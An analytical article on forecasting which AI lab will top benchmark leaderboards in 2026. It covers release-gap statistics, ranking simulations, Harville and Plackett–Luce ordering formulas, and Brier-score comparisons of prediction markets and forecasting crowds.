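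A gap in a product line is a weaker sign. In late August, seven of the eight panellists who forecast Kalshi's LiveBench contract noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series had no model under its coding brand, Codex, and thought that releasing one was the event most likely to change the outcome, according to 商傳媒. One week later, OpenAI released a new generation, GPT-6 Astra. The panel was right to expect something important from OpenAI, but a forecaster waiting for a Codex model could have missed it.

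Executives' promises are even weaker evidence. In late August, Elon Musk said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Intelligence Index, and no model from SpaceXAI scored above 50. Leaked release dates can be better evidence, and people trade on them, but they don't show how well a model will score.

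### Task strengths, staff and automated research

A lab's relative strength at each type of task seems to last longer than an overall lead. OpenAI's weakness in software engineering persisted from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the new model ranked first on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks. On Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than the model it replaced, mainly because it more often omitted key facts when answering questions about code.

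Coding makes up 25% of the Intelligence Index, so OpenAI's next model would need to gain 12 points in coding to close a three-point overall gap if it improved at nothing else. A forecaster should therefore give Anthropic a better chance on a coding question than on a broad index, but only after checking which test the question uses. On LiveBench's coding average in August, Anthropic had the top model, but OpenAI had four of the top six.

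News about staff is harder to use. Axios reported in late August that Google had lost a string of senior AI researchers, including its chief scientist, and suggested that Meta or SpaceX might take Google's place. By early November, Google was first on both the Intelligence Index and Arena's text ranking. A model released in the autumn is largely the work of people who were at the lab in the spring and summer, so departures should affect a forecast for next year more than one for next month. Even then, outsiders can't easily tell how much one researcher mattered.

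A lab's use of AI in its own research could be the most important input, because it may let a lead compound, but there is no good way to compare labs on it. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued the researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay. Usage that doubles every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and OpenAI's models have not improved nearly that fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is more relevant because it measured how fast capabilities were advancing, but the two figures measure different things, so they can't show which lab gets more from its automated researchers.

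### A forecast that depended on its weights

In January 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast for AI 2027, tried to combine inputs like these into one answer. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs on five factors, with 1 as the best, to forecast which lab would lead at the end of the year.

| Lab | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
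|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but the author picked Anthropic because they thought talent and research automation matter more than the other three factors. They didn't specify how much more. If those two factors each have weight w and the other three each have weight 1, Google's total is 4 + 6w and Anthropic's is 11 + 2w. Lower totals are better, so Anthropic ranks ahead of Google when w is above 1.75. At w = 1.75, talent and research automation make up 54% of the total weight, compared with 40% when all five factors count equally.

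Other reasonable choices change the answer too:

| Method | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | Google |
| Talent and automation count double | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | Anthropic |
| Leave out data | 2.25 | 2.0 | 2.75 | Anthropic |
| Equal weights, Epoch AI's compute order | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Three-way tie |

FutureSearch had a decent argument for giving data less weight, because Anthropic had the best models despite having the least data. Of the five factors, the compute ranking has held up least well. FutureSearch ranked xAI second and OpenAI fourth, partly because of the data centres xAI was planning, but Epoch AI's later estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI first and xAI fifth. With Epoch's order, the three leading labs tie, and any extra weight on compute puts OpenAI first, so the same five factors can produce three different winners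 depending on the weights and compute ranking used.

Ranks also don't show the size of each gap. OpenAI's 10% advantage in compute over Google DeepMind and Meta's 60% advantage over SpaceXAI each count as one place. The average counts some advantages twice, because model quality partly results from the other four factors.

By late November the pick of Anthropic looked good, since it was first or tied for first on both broad indexes. But Google, which the equal-weight average had picked, led Arena's text ranking. FutureSearch had asked about the quality of a company's AI "broadly construed", without saying how the question would be resolved, so a supporter of either method could claim success. The forecast also gave no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. One good pick is only weak evidence that the chosen weights were right, because Anthropic also comes first if data is given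 no weight.

### Delays, withdrawals and comebacks

Some of the most important events of 2026 did not follow from any trend. A US government directive took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June, and ProPakistani reported that it also covered Claude Mythos 5, a related model. Those 19 days are about 6% of the year to the end of November, a crude starting estimate of the risk that a leading model is off the market on any given day. If a forecasting question still counts suspended models, the risk that a suspension changes the answer is close to zero.

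Google's trouble was technical. 商傳媒 reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because Google had struggled to meet its internal performance targets. Google's best model ranked 16th on LiveBench's coding average at the time. But on 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on ECI in Epoch AI's newsletter, closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February, and two weeks later Google led two major rankings. The delay was good evidence about Gemini 3.5 Pro but not about the models that followed. It may have been a mildly good sign for later releases, because a lab that holds back a disappointing model has time to improve it.

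In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

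The release pause matters more than the training delay for public rankings over the next few months. At one model every 39 days, Anthropic's next release would have been due around 20 December. A forecaster should now expect it later, though there is no new date, and it could be a larger jump than usual once the filters are ready. The training delay affects a model further off. At the recent pace, that six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 ECI points, which is enough to decide a close contest but less than the gain from one ordinary release. The release pause has no direct effect on a question that includes unreleased models, because Anthropic can still build and use them.

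Forecasters can easily rule out a comeback too early. After the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. xAI became part of SpaceX, which agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. In late August, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and just below Claude Fable 5. An investor told Axios that neither Meta nor xAI had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said that Meta still felt behind.

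That was a fair description on most tests. But by late November Meta, which FutureSearch had ranked last of five for model quality in January, had a model above every Anthropic and OpenAI model on Arena's text ranking. SpaceXAI's recovery had faded on the Intelligence Index by the end of October. In August the two comebacks had looked much alike, and a forecaster would have had good reason to give each company a small and roughly equal chance of leading.

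## Turning the evidence into a probability for each lab

A forecaster who has judged each lab's next release still has to turn those judgments into probabilities that add up to 100%. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the horizon by counting the days until the moment named in the resolution rule.
2. For each lab, estimate the chance that it will release a serious new model before then.
3. Estimate the chance that this model will beat the score now in first place.
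4. Combine these chances to find how often each lab would come out on top.
5. Set aside some probability for labs that are not on the list.
6. Average the result with an outside forecast, such as a market price or a base rate.

### Three labs, counted by hand

Suppose lab A holds the lead and labs B and C are its rivals. The numbers are invented:

| Lab | Chance of a release before the date | Chance that the release beats the present best | Chance of both |
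|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Each of the three labs either beats the old score or doesn't, which makes eight possible cases. If the labs' results are independent, the probability of each case is the product of the probabilities of the three labs' results. When several labs beat the old score, we assume each is equally likely to be on top.

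| Labs that beat the old score | Probability | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 44.2% | A |
| A only | 0.21 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 11.8% | A |
| B only | 0.79 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 19.0% | B |
| C only | 0.79 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 11.1% | C |
| A and B | 0.21 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 5.0% | A or B, half each |
| A and C | 0.21 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 2.9% | A or C, half each |
| B and C | 0.79 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 4.7% | B or C, half each |
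| All three | 0.21 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 1.3% | A, B or C, a third each |

Adding up each lab's share gives A 60%, B 24% and C 15%. A is far ahead even though B is more likely to beat the old score. This is because A also wins if no lab beats that score, which accounts for 44 of A's 60 percentage points.

News about release dates can therefore change a short-range forecast a great deal. If a credible leak raises B's chance of a release from 50% to 80%, and nothing else changes, the forecast becomes 47% for A, 39% for B and 14% for C.

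A longer horizon wears away A's advantage. Suppose the first calculation covered one quarter, and that in every further quarter each lab has the same chance as before of beating the old score if it has not yet done so:

| Horizon | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 60% | 24% | 15% |
| 2 quarters | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 4 quarters | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| 8 quarters | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| Until all three have beaten it | 33% | 33% | 33% |

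B is the favourite after a year because it is the lab most likely to have beaten the old score by then. Once all three labs have beaten it, B loses that advantage too, and each lab's chance settles at a third.

The equal thirds come from assuming that all successful labs are equally likely to lead. A forecaster with good reason to think that B's best model will be the strongest twice as often as A's or C's should split those cases 2:1:1, which makes the long-run chances 50% for B and 25% each for A and C.

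The last adjustment reserves some probability for labs that are not on the list. All 18 models that led ECI from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, so the chance that the next leading model comes from another lab is (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5%. In the example, there is only a 56% chance that any listed lab beats the old score, which suggests reserving about 3% (5% × 56%). Raising this to 5% is sensible because the record covers a single index and can't include labs that don't exist yet. Scaling the three listed labs down in proportion gives A 57%, B 23%, C 15% and any other lab 5%.

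### Taking the inputs from each lab's record

The forecaster has to define a release in the same way in steps 2 and 3. If minor models count as releases, the chance of a release goes up and the chance that it takes first place goes down. One workable definition is a model that beats its own lab's previous best score. Epoch AI's data from September 2024 to 1 September 2026 give these gaps between such models on ECI:

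| Lab | Finished gaps | Median | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 58 days | 28 and 120 days |
| Anthropic | 9 | 70 days | 12 and 125 days |
| Google | 7 | 78 days | 41 and 175 days |

Counting only the finished gaps between a lab's own records makes labs look faster than they are, because it leaves out the current wait. On 1 September, OpenAI had gone 131 days without beating its own record, longer than any of its nine finished gaps. GPT-6 Astra beat the record two days later, after 133 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days after that.

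With those two added, OpenAI's record has eleven gaps. On 5 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was 18 days old, and all eleven gaps had lasted longer than that. A better model by 31 December would mean a gap of at most 44 days, and only one of the eleven was that short. By the rule of succession, the chance of a better model by then is 2/13, or 15%. By 31 March 2027, the limit rises to 134 days. All eleven gaps were shorter than that, so the chance is 12/13, or 92%. These figures don't account for leaks or announcements, so a forecaster should use judgment to adjust for them.

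Forecasters can use a lab's past gains to estimate the chance that a release will take first place. On 1 September, Google's best ECI score was 157.1, 5.4 points behind Claude Fable 5. Two of Google's seven improvements since September 2024 had been larger than 5.4 points, so the corrected chance was 3/9, or 33%. By late October, Google had gained about nine points and passed Claude Fable 5 with a score of 166. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached 166 in September, so Google still did not take the lead.

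### Simulating the race

Hand counting becomes impractical when there are six labs that may each release several models. A simulation replaces it by playing out the period thousands of times with random numbers. One run goes like this:

1. Start with each lab's present best score and the age of that model.
2. Draw the date of each lab's next release from its past gaps, leaving out gaps shorter than the present model's age. Keep drawing until the dates pass the settlement date.
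3. Draw one deviation for each lab, which says how far its models tend to be above or below the industry trend in this run.
4. Give every new model a score equal to the trend on its release date, plus the lab's deviation, plus a fresh deviation for that model.
5. Adjust the scores for measurement error and for refits before settlement.
6. Apply the resolution rule, including its treatment of ties, and record the winner.

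A lab's probability is the share of simulation runs it wins. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. More runs reduce this random error but not the error from bad inputs.

The simulation should include the trend, even though it raises all labs' scores equally, because labs release on different days. At 14 points a year, a model released 60 days after a rival's is expected to score 2.3 points higher. If each model's own deviation from the trend has a standard deviation of 1.1 points and the labs are otherwise equal, the later model is better 93% of the time. The hand count gave the two models equal chances of being on top, which is a poor approximation when release dates are far apart.

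Anthropic's results show why a simulation should give each lab its own deviation from the trend. From Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, seven consecutive models that improved on Anthropic's best ECI score were between 2.2 and 5.6 points below Epoch's trend line for record-setting models. They averaged 4.1 points below it, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A simulation that drew a new deviation for every model from one pool shared by all labs would have overrated Anthropic each time.

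A forecaster also has to avoid counting measurement error twice. Published scores scatter around the trend partly because the tests are imprecise, so a spread estimated from those scores already includes measurement error for new models. For models already scored, the forecaster only needs to allow for changes to the published results. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro changed by about a point twice in the summer of 2026, so one point is a reasonable allowance for the gap between two such models.

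The trend and the spreads are estimates, so a ranking simulation should draw new values for them in each run, for example by refitting them to one of Epoch AI's 500 resampled versions of the index. If it uses the same best guess in every run, its probabilities will usually be too close to 0 or 100%.

### The assumptions that matter most

The spread of scores has the largest effect when the labs are close. For example, suppose a favourite has an expected lead of 2 points over its only rival, and both labs' scores vary normally and independently. If each lab's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the favourite leads 83% of the time. This falls to 68% with a standard deviation of 3 points and 59% with 6 points.

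The labs are close enough for this to matter. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. That gap is equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

**Correlation between labs** reduces the uncertainty about their order. If the two labs in the example each have a standard deviation of 3 points but a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because both depend on the same new chips, the favourite's chance rises from 68% to 83%, as it would if both standard deviations were halved. A forecaster who measures how much each lab's scores vary but treats the labs as independent will underestimate the favourite's chance.

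The mistake doesn't arise if the forecaster starts from win probabilities and works backwards to the scores. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008), in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, point out that when win probabilities are given and running times are normally distributed, an equal correlation between every pair of horses gives each finishing order the same probability as no correlation would. Unequal correlations do matter. For example, if labs B and C share a supplier that A doesn't use, a delay there hurts both of A's rivals.

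**Clustered releases** can help or hurt the incumbent. Between 16 and 24 April 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models. With so many labs, some releases will cluster by chance, but companies also have reasons to respond quickly to a rival's launch.

In the hand-counted example, suppose C beats the old score only when B does too. A's chance of leading rises from 60% to 72%, because B and C then threaten A on fewer occasions. If B and C never both succeed, A's chance of leading falls to 55%. A also gains if it can respond to rivals. If it has the same 21% chance of beating the old score, but does so only when a rival already has, its chance of leading is 66%.

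**Thick tails** matter most for labs that are well behind. Claude Fable 5, released 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.5 points above the trend line. Seven earlier Anthropic models had averaged 4.1 points below it. Under a normal distribution fitted to those seven, the chance of a result that good was about one in 90,000. Under a Student-t distribution, which has thicker tails and allows for the small sample, it was about one in 270. Epoch AI uses the Student-t for scatter around its trend, and a ranking simulation should use it or a wider distribution. Even one in 270 was probably too low, because the older Claude models were a weak guide to a new and stronger product line.

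Forecasts a year or more ahead should also let a lab's deviation drift. *A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports* (Glickman and Hennessy, 2015) models each competitor's ability as a random walk, which adds a small random change each period. If a lab's quarterly changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, its total change over four quarters has a standard deviation of 4 points, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Without drift, a simulation would treat Anthropic's 4-point disadvantage of early 2026 as permanent.

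### Forecasting the whole order

Some questions ask who will be second or third, or whether a lab will be in the top three. A well-known shortcut needs only each lab's chance of being first. Harville (2008), in *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions*, a paper first published in 1973, applied it to horse races. Statisticians call the same model Plackett–Luce:

P(i first, j second, k third) = pᵢ × pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ) × pₖ/(1 − pᵢ − pⱼ)

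After the winner is removed, each remaining competitor's chance of being next is in proportion to its original chance of winning. With A at 60.4%, B at 24.3% and C at 15.3%, the chance of the order A, B, C is 0.604 × 0.243/0.396, or 37%. The other orders follow in the same way:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 37% |
| A, C, B | 23% |
| B, A, C | 19% |
| C, A, B | 11% |
| B, C, A | 5% |
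| C, B, A | 4% |

A therefore finishes second 30% of the time and last 9%. To generate random orders from the formula, a forecaster can draw an exponentially distributed waiting time for each lab, with a rate equal to its chance of winning, and sort the labs from shortest time to longest. *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (Inariba, 2026) describes this method for poker tournaments, where players use the same formula to estimate finishing places from chip stacks. The method is equivalent to giving the labs Gumbel-distributed scores with equal spreads and ranking them by score.

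The formula is less reliable for second and third place than for first, because it takes the chances of winning as inputs. In horse racing, it overestimates a beaten favourite's chance of coming second. A favourite that loses has often run worse than usual, and the formula doesn't account for this.

Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992), in *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions*, corrected Harville's formula by raising the win probabilities to the power 0.76 when calculating second place and 0.62 when calculating third, then rescaling them to add up to 100%. Powers below 1 bring the competitors' chances closer together. In 1,809 Hong Kong races, the corrected formula gave the actual top-three finishing order a probability about 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than Harville's did on average.

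*The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* reports that this small gain led to higher profits at lower risk with US and Hong Kong data, but made little difference with Japanese data.

Forecasters should not copy the racing correction for AI labs, because over short horizons it can move the numbers in the wrong direction. A horse's earlier times don't count in a race, but an incumbent lab keeps its old score. In the hand-counted example, A comes last only if B and C both beat A's old score and A either fails to beat it or still finishes behind both. The chance of that is 5%, but Harville's formula gives 9%, and the corrected version, using the power of 0.67 that Lo and Bacon-Shone found for four-horse races, gives 12%.

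A simulation avoids the problem because every run ranks all the labs. The formula is still useful when a forecaster has only market prices for first place, or when the forecast is for a date so distant that every lab will have replaced its current models.

### Combining the result with a market price or a base rate

Suppose the model gives A a 57% chance and a prediction market gives it 70%, after correcting the prices so that they add up to 100%. The simplest combination is the average, 63.5%. The Brier score gives an exact reason for doing this. For two forecasts p and q and an outcome o:

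((p + q)/2 − o)² = ½[(p − o)² + (q − o)²] − ((p − q)/2)²

The average of the two forecasts always scores better than the mean of their separate scores, and the gain grows with the square of their disagreement. Here the gain is 0.065², or about 0.004. But the average can still score worse than the better of the two forecasts. If A leads, the market scores 0.090 and the average scores a worse 0.133.

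Forecasters sometimes average the log-odds instead. For 57% and 70%, this makes almost no difference. If a long shot gets 2% from one source and 20% from the other, the ordinary average is 11% and the log-odds average is 7%. The ordinary average is safer if the 20% estimate may account for a release that the 2% estimate leaves out.

Equal weights are a reasonable start when there is no record of each source's accuracy. The same method works with a base rate, such as a survival curve's estimate of the chance that the current leader will still be ahead. A forecaster can give the base rate more weight when the model depends on only a few past releases, as it does for every lab here.

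The model should get less weight in the last days before settlement. By then traders may have seen a leaked date or an anonymous test version on Arena, while the simulation still draws dates from gaps of two or three months. It should also get less weight after an event missing from its data, such as Anthropic's pause on general releases. A forecaster can lower Anthropic's release chance by hand, but has to judge how much to lower it.

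A large disagreement between the model and the market is a reason to reread the resolution rule before changing any numbers. The market may be based on scores without style control, while the model uses scores with it. If the rule doesn't explain the disagreement, the forecaster can vary the main assumptions and see how much the answer changes. In the example, A's chance ranged from 55% to 72% depending on how often B and C were assumed to succeed together. A market price of 70% is within that range, so the model gives little reason to bet against it.

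The sources also have to be reasonably independent. If a forecaster set B's chance of a release by looking at the market, the model already includes the market's estimate, and averaging the two counts that estimate twice. It is better to write down the model's probabilities before looking at the price.

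## How prediction markets and forecasting crowds have done

Prediction markets and forecasting crowds have usually favored the right lab in the last few weeks before settlement. Three months or more ahead, they have done little or no better than giving every lab an equal chance, depending on how one counts overlapping questions. The usable record covers about two years and mostly concerns Arena's text ranking.

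### Six questions on Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open is a public website where volunteers state probabilities and update them as news arrives. Its question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) opened when OpenAI led the Arena leaderboard and resolved to Google eleven months later. The site opened more questions with the same title in May, June and November 2025 and in February 2026. It also ran a yes/no version, *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025).

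| Opened | Settlement date | First at opening | Crowd forecast | Time left at that forecast | First at settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Dec 2024 | 14 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | Google 93%, OpenAI 3%, Anthropic 3% | About a day | Google |
| 23 May 2025 | 22 May 2026 | Google | Google 52%, OpenAI 20%, Anthropic 13% | About 5½ months | Anthropic |
| 4 June 2025 | 30 Sept 2025 | Google | Google 84%, OpenAI 10%, Anthropic 4% | About a day | Google |
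| 3 Oct 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | Google | Google 96% | A few weeks at most | Google |
| 14 Nov 2025 | 13 Nov 2026 | Google | Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13% | About 10 months | Google |
| 11 Feb 2026 | 29 May 2026 | Google | Anthropic 34%, Google 30%, xAI 22% | 3½ months | Anthropic |

Good Judgment Open lists Google as the winner of the questions that settled in September and November 2025. The other four outcomes follow from Arena's standings around each date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was still first on 5 February 2026, so it almost certainly led on 12 December. Google also had the top two models in the scores that IT之家 published for 9 to 15 November 2026.

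The best evidence for May 2026 comes from traders. A 17 May copy of Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of May?* shows Anthropic at 93%, and a later tracking page, *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of May*, shows it at 98.9%. The tracking page also marks the contract as settled on 26 May, five days before the official check, so the price it lists is better evidence than its "settled" label.

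The 93% in the table's first row is less impressive than it looks. The question ran for almost a year, and this is the crowd's final forecast, from a time when anyone could see Google in first place. Only 67 people took part, compared with an average of 159 for the site's older questions.

The six questions also provide fewer than six independent tests. Two settled a week apart in May 2026, and a forecaster who got one right would probably have got the other right too. Three others settled between September and December 2025, during Google's long run in first place. A forecaster who expected Google to lead all summer would have been wrong in August, when GPT-5 interrupted that lead, but would still have scored well in September.

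### One release, two horizons

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In about a month around that date, the crowd's probability that Google would be first on 12 December rose from 74% to 96%. Over roughly the same period, its probability that Google would be first in May 2026 rose only from 46% to 52%. The difference makes sense because a strong new model can keep a lab ahead for a few weeks but probably not for six months.

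On the May question, most of Google's gain came from Anthropic, which fell from 21% to 13% and then won. On the November 2026 question, forecasters cut Google from 53% to 41% and raised OpenAI from 9% to 20% in a month around the turn of the year, but Google was first on the day. In both cases, the forecast from a month earlier was better. This suggests that the crowd reacted too strongly to the latest release, though two cases can't show that long-range updates are generally worthless.

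### Markets on the end of 2025

In the first week of January 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 36% chance of topping LMArena's LLM leaderboards at the end of the year, OpenAI 33%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 10%, according to the description of a play-money market, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025). Google, the traders' favourite by only three percentage points, won.

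In the same week, Polymarket gave Google an 83% chance of leading at the end of January, according to a post by Mousterou (2025). The survival curve for three equally strong labs, based on the ECI record, gives a leading lab an 83% chance of still leading after four weeks and a 35% chance after a year. Traders therefore gave Google almost exactly the same odds as the leader of an even race. The match is partly luck, because Arena is a different measure from the ECI and Google shared first place with OpenAI at the time.

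Prices moved a lot during the year. Kubinec describes how Kalshi's contract on the same leaderboard traded in *Prediction markets*, a late December 2025 issue of the newsletter The Deep View. ChatGPT was the favourite when trading opened in November 2024. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, and was briefly ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini then climbed slowly and jumped to over 91% shortly after Gemini 3 came out. On a separate contract, the price of a Chinese model taking first place passed 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but had fallen to about 2% by December.

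Market prices for Grok and for Chinese labs each peaked after one impressive release, but neither Grok nor a Chinese lab went on to win. That alone doesn't make the prices wrong, but a buyer who used either price to plan a year ahead would have changed plans twice without benefit.

PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* shows Google at 99.9% by the settlement date. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* covers a second Polymarket contract, which used scores with style control on and also resolved to Google.

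### Markets on 2026

At the end of 2025, traders expected Google to stay in front. Kubinec reported Polymarket prices that gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Google lost the lead after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. PredictMarketCap's *AI Markets*, which collects prices from several exchanges, shows how far expectations had moved by March.

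| Date of price | Contract settles | Prices | First at settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Dec 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 | Google 74% | Anthropic |
| Late Dec 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Google 65% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 82%, Google 7%, OpenAI 3% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic 55%, Google 23%, OpenAI 11% | Anthropic |
| 17 May 2026 | 31 May 2026 | Anthropic 93%, Google 8% | Anthropic |
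| 13 Oct 2026 | 31 Oct 2026 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% | Google |
| March 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | Anthropic 48%, Google 26%, OpenAI 14%, xAI 11% | Open |

These outcomes also come from Arena's standings rather than from the exchanges. The June and October outcomes are the least certain. For June, the evidence is that Anthropic led in May and again in early August, with no sign among other labs' surviving models that the lead changed in between. For October, it is that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above every rival lab's model in mid-November and already had many votes by then.

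Google missed first place in March by a small margin. Cherry AI's *モデルランキング* (2026), an automatic copy of Arena's ranking, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 1504 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1493 on 29 March. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of votes against the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another that month. With four labs so close and three months to go, a 74% chance was too high for any of them. The equal-labs curve gives a leader a 59% chance of still being first after 13 weeks and 43% after 26, well below what traders paid for Google. Google's long run in 2025 was a reason for a higher estimate than the curve's, but probably not that much higher.

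The October price comes from 商傳媒, which reported that Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched Muse Wonder, while OpenAI's was below 1%. Traders were right about Google and about OpenAI's weakness in Arena's votes. They may have underrated Meta, because they gave Anthropic more than six times Meta's chance, yet a month later Muse Wonder ranked slightly above Anthropic's best model on text.

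The contracts for the end of 2026 have not settled. In July, OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* described Polymarket traders as overwhelmingly behind Anthropic. By late November, Google led the text ranking, with Meta second among the labs. Traders who bought Anthropic contracts in the summer now need it to overtake both labs within a month, while its general releases are paused.

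### Scores against two simple rivals

A forecast can pick the wrong lab and still be useful, so it is fairer to score the probabilities. For a question with several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. To make the contracts comparable, the table reduces each one to five answers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and any other lab. A forecaster who gives each answer 20% always scores 0.80. A forecaster who is certain that the incumbent will stay in the lead scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong.

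| Forecast | Horizon | Its score | Incumbent stays | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Jan 2025, for end of 2025 | 12 months | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Good Judgment Open, Dec 2025, for 22 May 2026 | 5½ months | 1.08 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Polymarket, Dec 2025, for end of March 2026 | 3 months | 1.09 or more | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Polymarket, Dec 2025, for end of June 2026 | 6 months | 0.84 or more | 2.00 | 0.80 |
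| Good Judgment Open, Jan 2026, for 13 Nov 2026 | 10 months | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Good Judgment Open, 11 Feb 2026, for 29 May 2026 | 3½ months | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| PredictMarketCap, March 2026, for end of June 2026 | 3 months | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Where the prices add up to more than 100%, the scores use corrected figures. There were two incumbents in January 2025, so the simple rival forecast is 50% for each. Only Google's price is known for the two Polymarket forecasts from December 2025, so the table shows their best possible scores, which assume that all the remaining probability was on Anthropic. Even these scores are worse than the score for a forecast of equal chances.

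On average, the seven forecasts scored between 0.70 and 0.88, depending on how traders had divided the remaining probability. Giving each lab an equal chance scored 0.80, and giving the incumbent a 100% chance scored 1.21. By this measure, crowds and markets did about as well as assigning equal chances.

But five of the seven forecasts settled between March and June 2026, and all five depended on whether Anthropic would lead in the spring. If those five count as one test, and the end of 2025 and November 2026 as one each, the averages are 0.59 to 0.67 for the forecasts, 0.70 for the incumbent and 0.80 for equal chances. The crowds do better in this comparison, which is probably the fairer one, but it rests on three events, so one more surprise could reverse the result.

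Giving the incumbent a 100% chance of leading is a poor way to use incumbency. A forecaster who gave the incumbent 50% and split the rest equally among the other options would score 0.31 when the incumbent led and 1.06 when it didn't. On the six forecasts with a single incumbent, that averages 0.81, no better than giving every option an equal chance.

The first crowd figures from February 2026 also call for caution, because the website started every answer at 20% and the forecast is from the first day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that Good Judgment Open recorded Google as the leader, so some of the forecasters who moved Anthropic up to 34% may have known about a model that the question's description left out.

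Scores are far better at shorter horizons. The September and November 2025 questions closed with scores of 0.04 and 0.01. The April 2026 contract scored 0.04 with more than a month to go, the May contract scored 0.01 two weeks out, and the October contract scored about 0.15. But simply predicting that the incumbent would stay in the lead would have scored a perfect 0 on the first four. In the last weeks, a forecaster can do nearly as well by reading the leaderboard as by following the market, unless a rival is about to release a model.

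### The disagreement over coding models

A prediction market and a panel gave different odds on the Kalshi contract for LiveBench's coding average, which settles on 31 December 2026. In late August, 商傳媒 reported that Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median probability of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. 商傳媒 describes the members as experts from different fields but names none of them, and its term for the group, roughly "AI jury", would also fit a panel of AI models. If they were AI models, they may have shared training data and made the same mistakes, so their eight forecasts might be little more informative than one or two.

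Traders seem to have put more weight on the current ranking, where Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by about two points, while the panel put more weight on what OpenAI might release in the remaining four months. The panel also took Google seriously, even though Google's best model ranked 16th, because only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had ever led the ranking.

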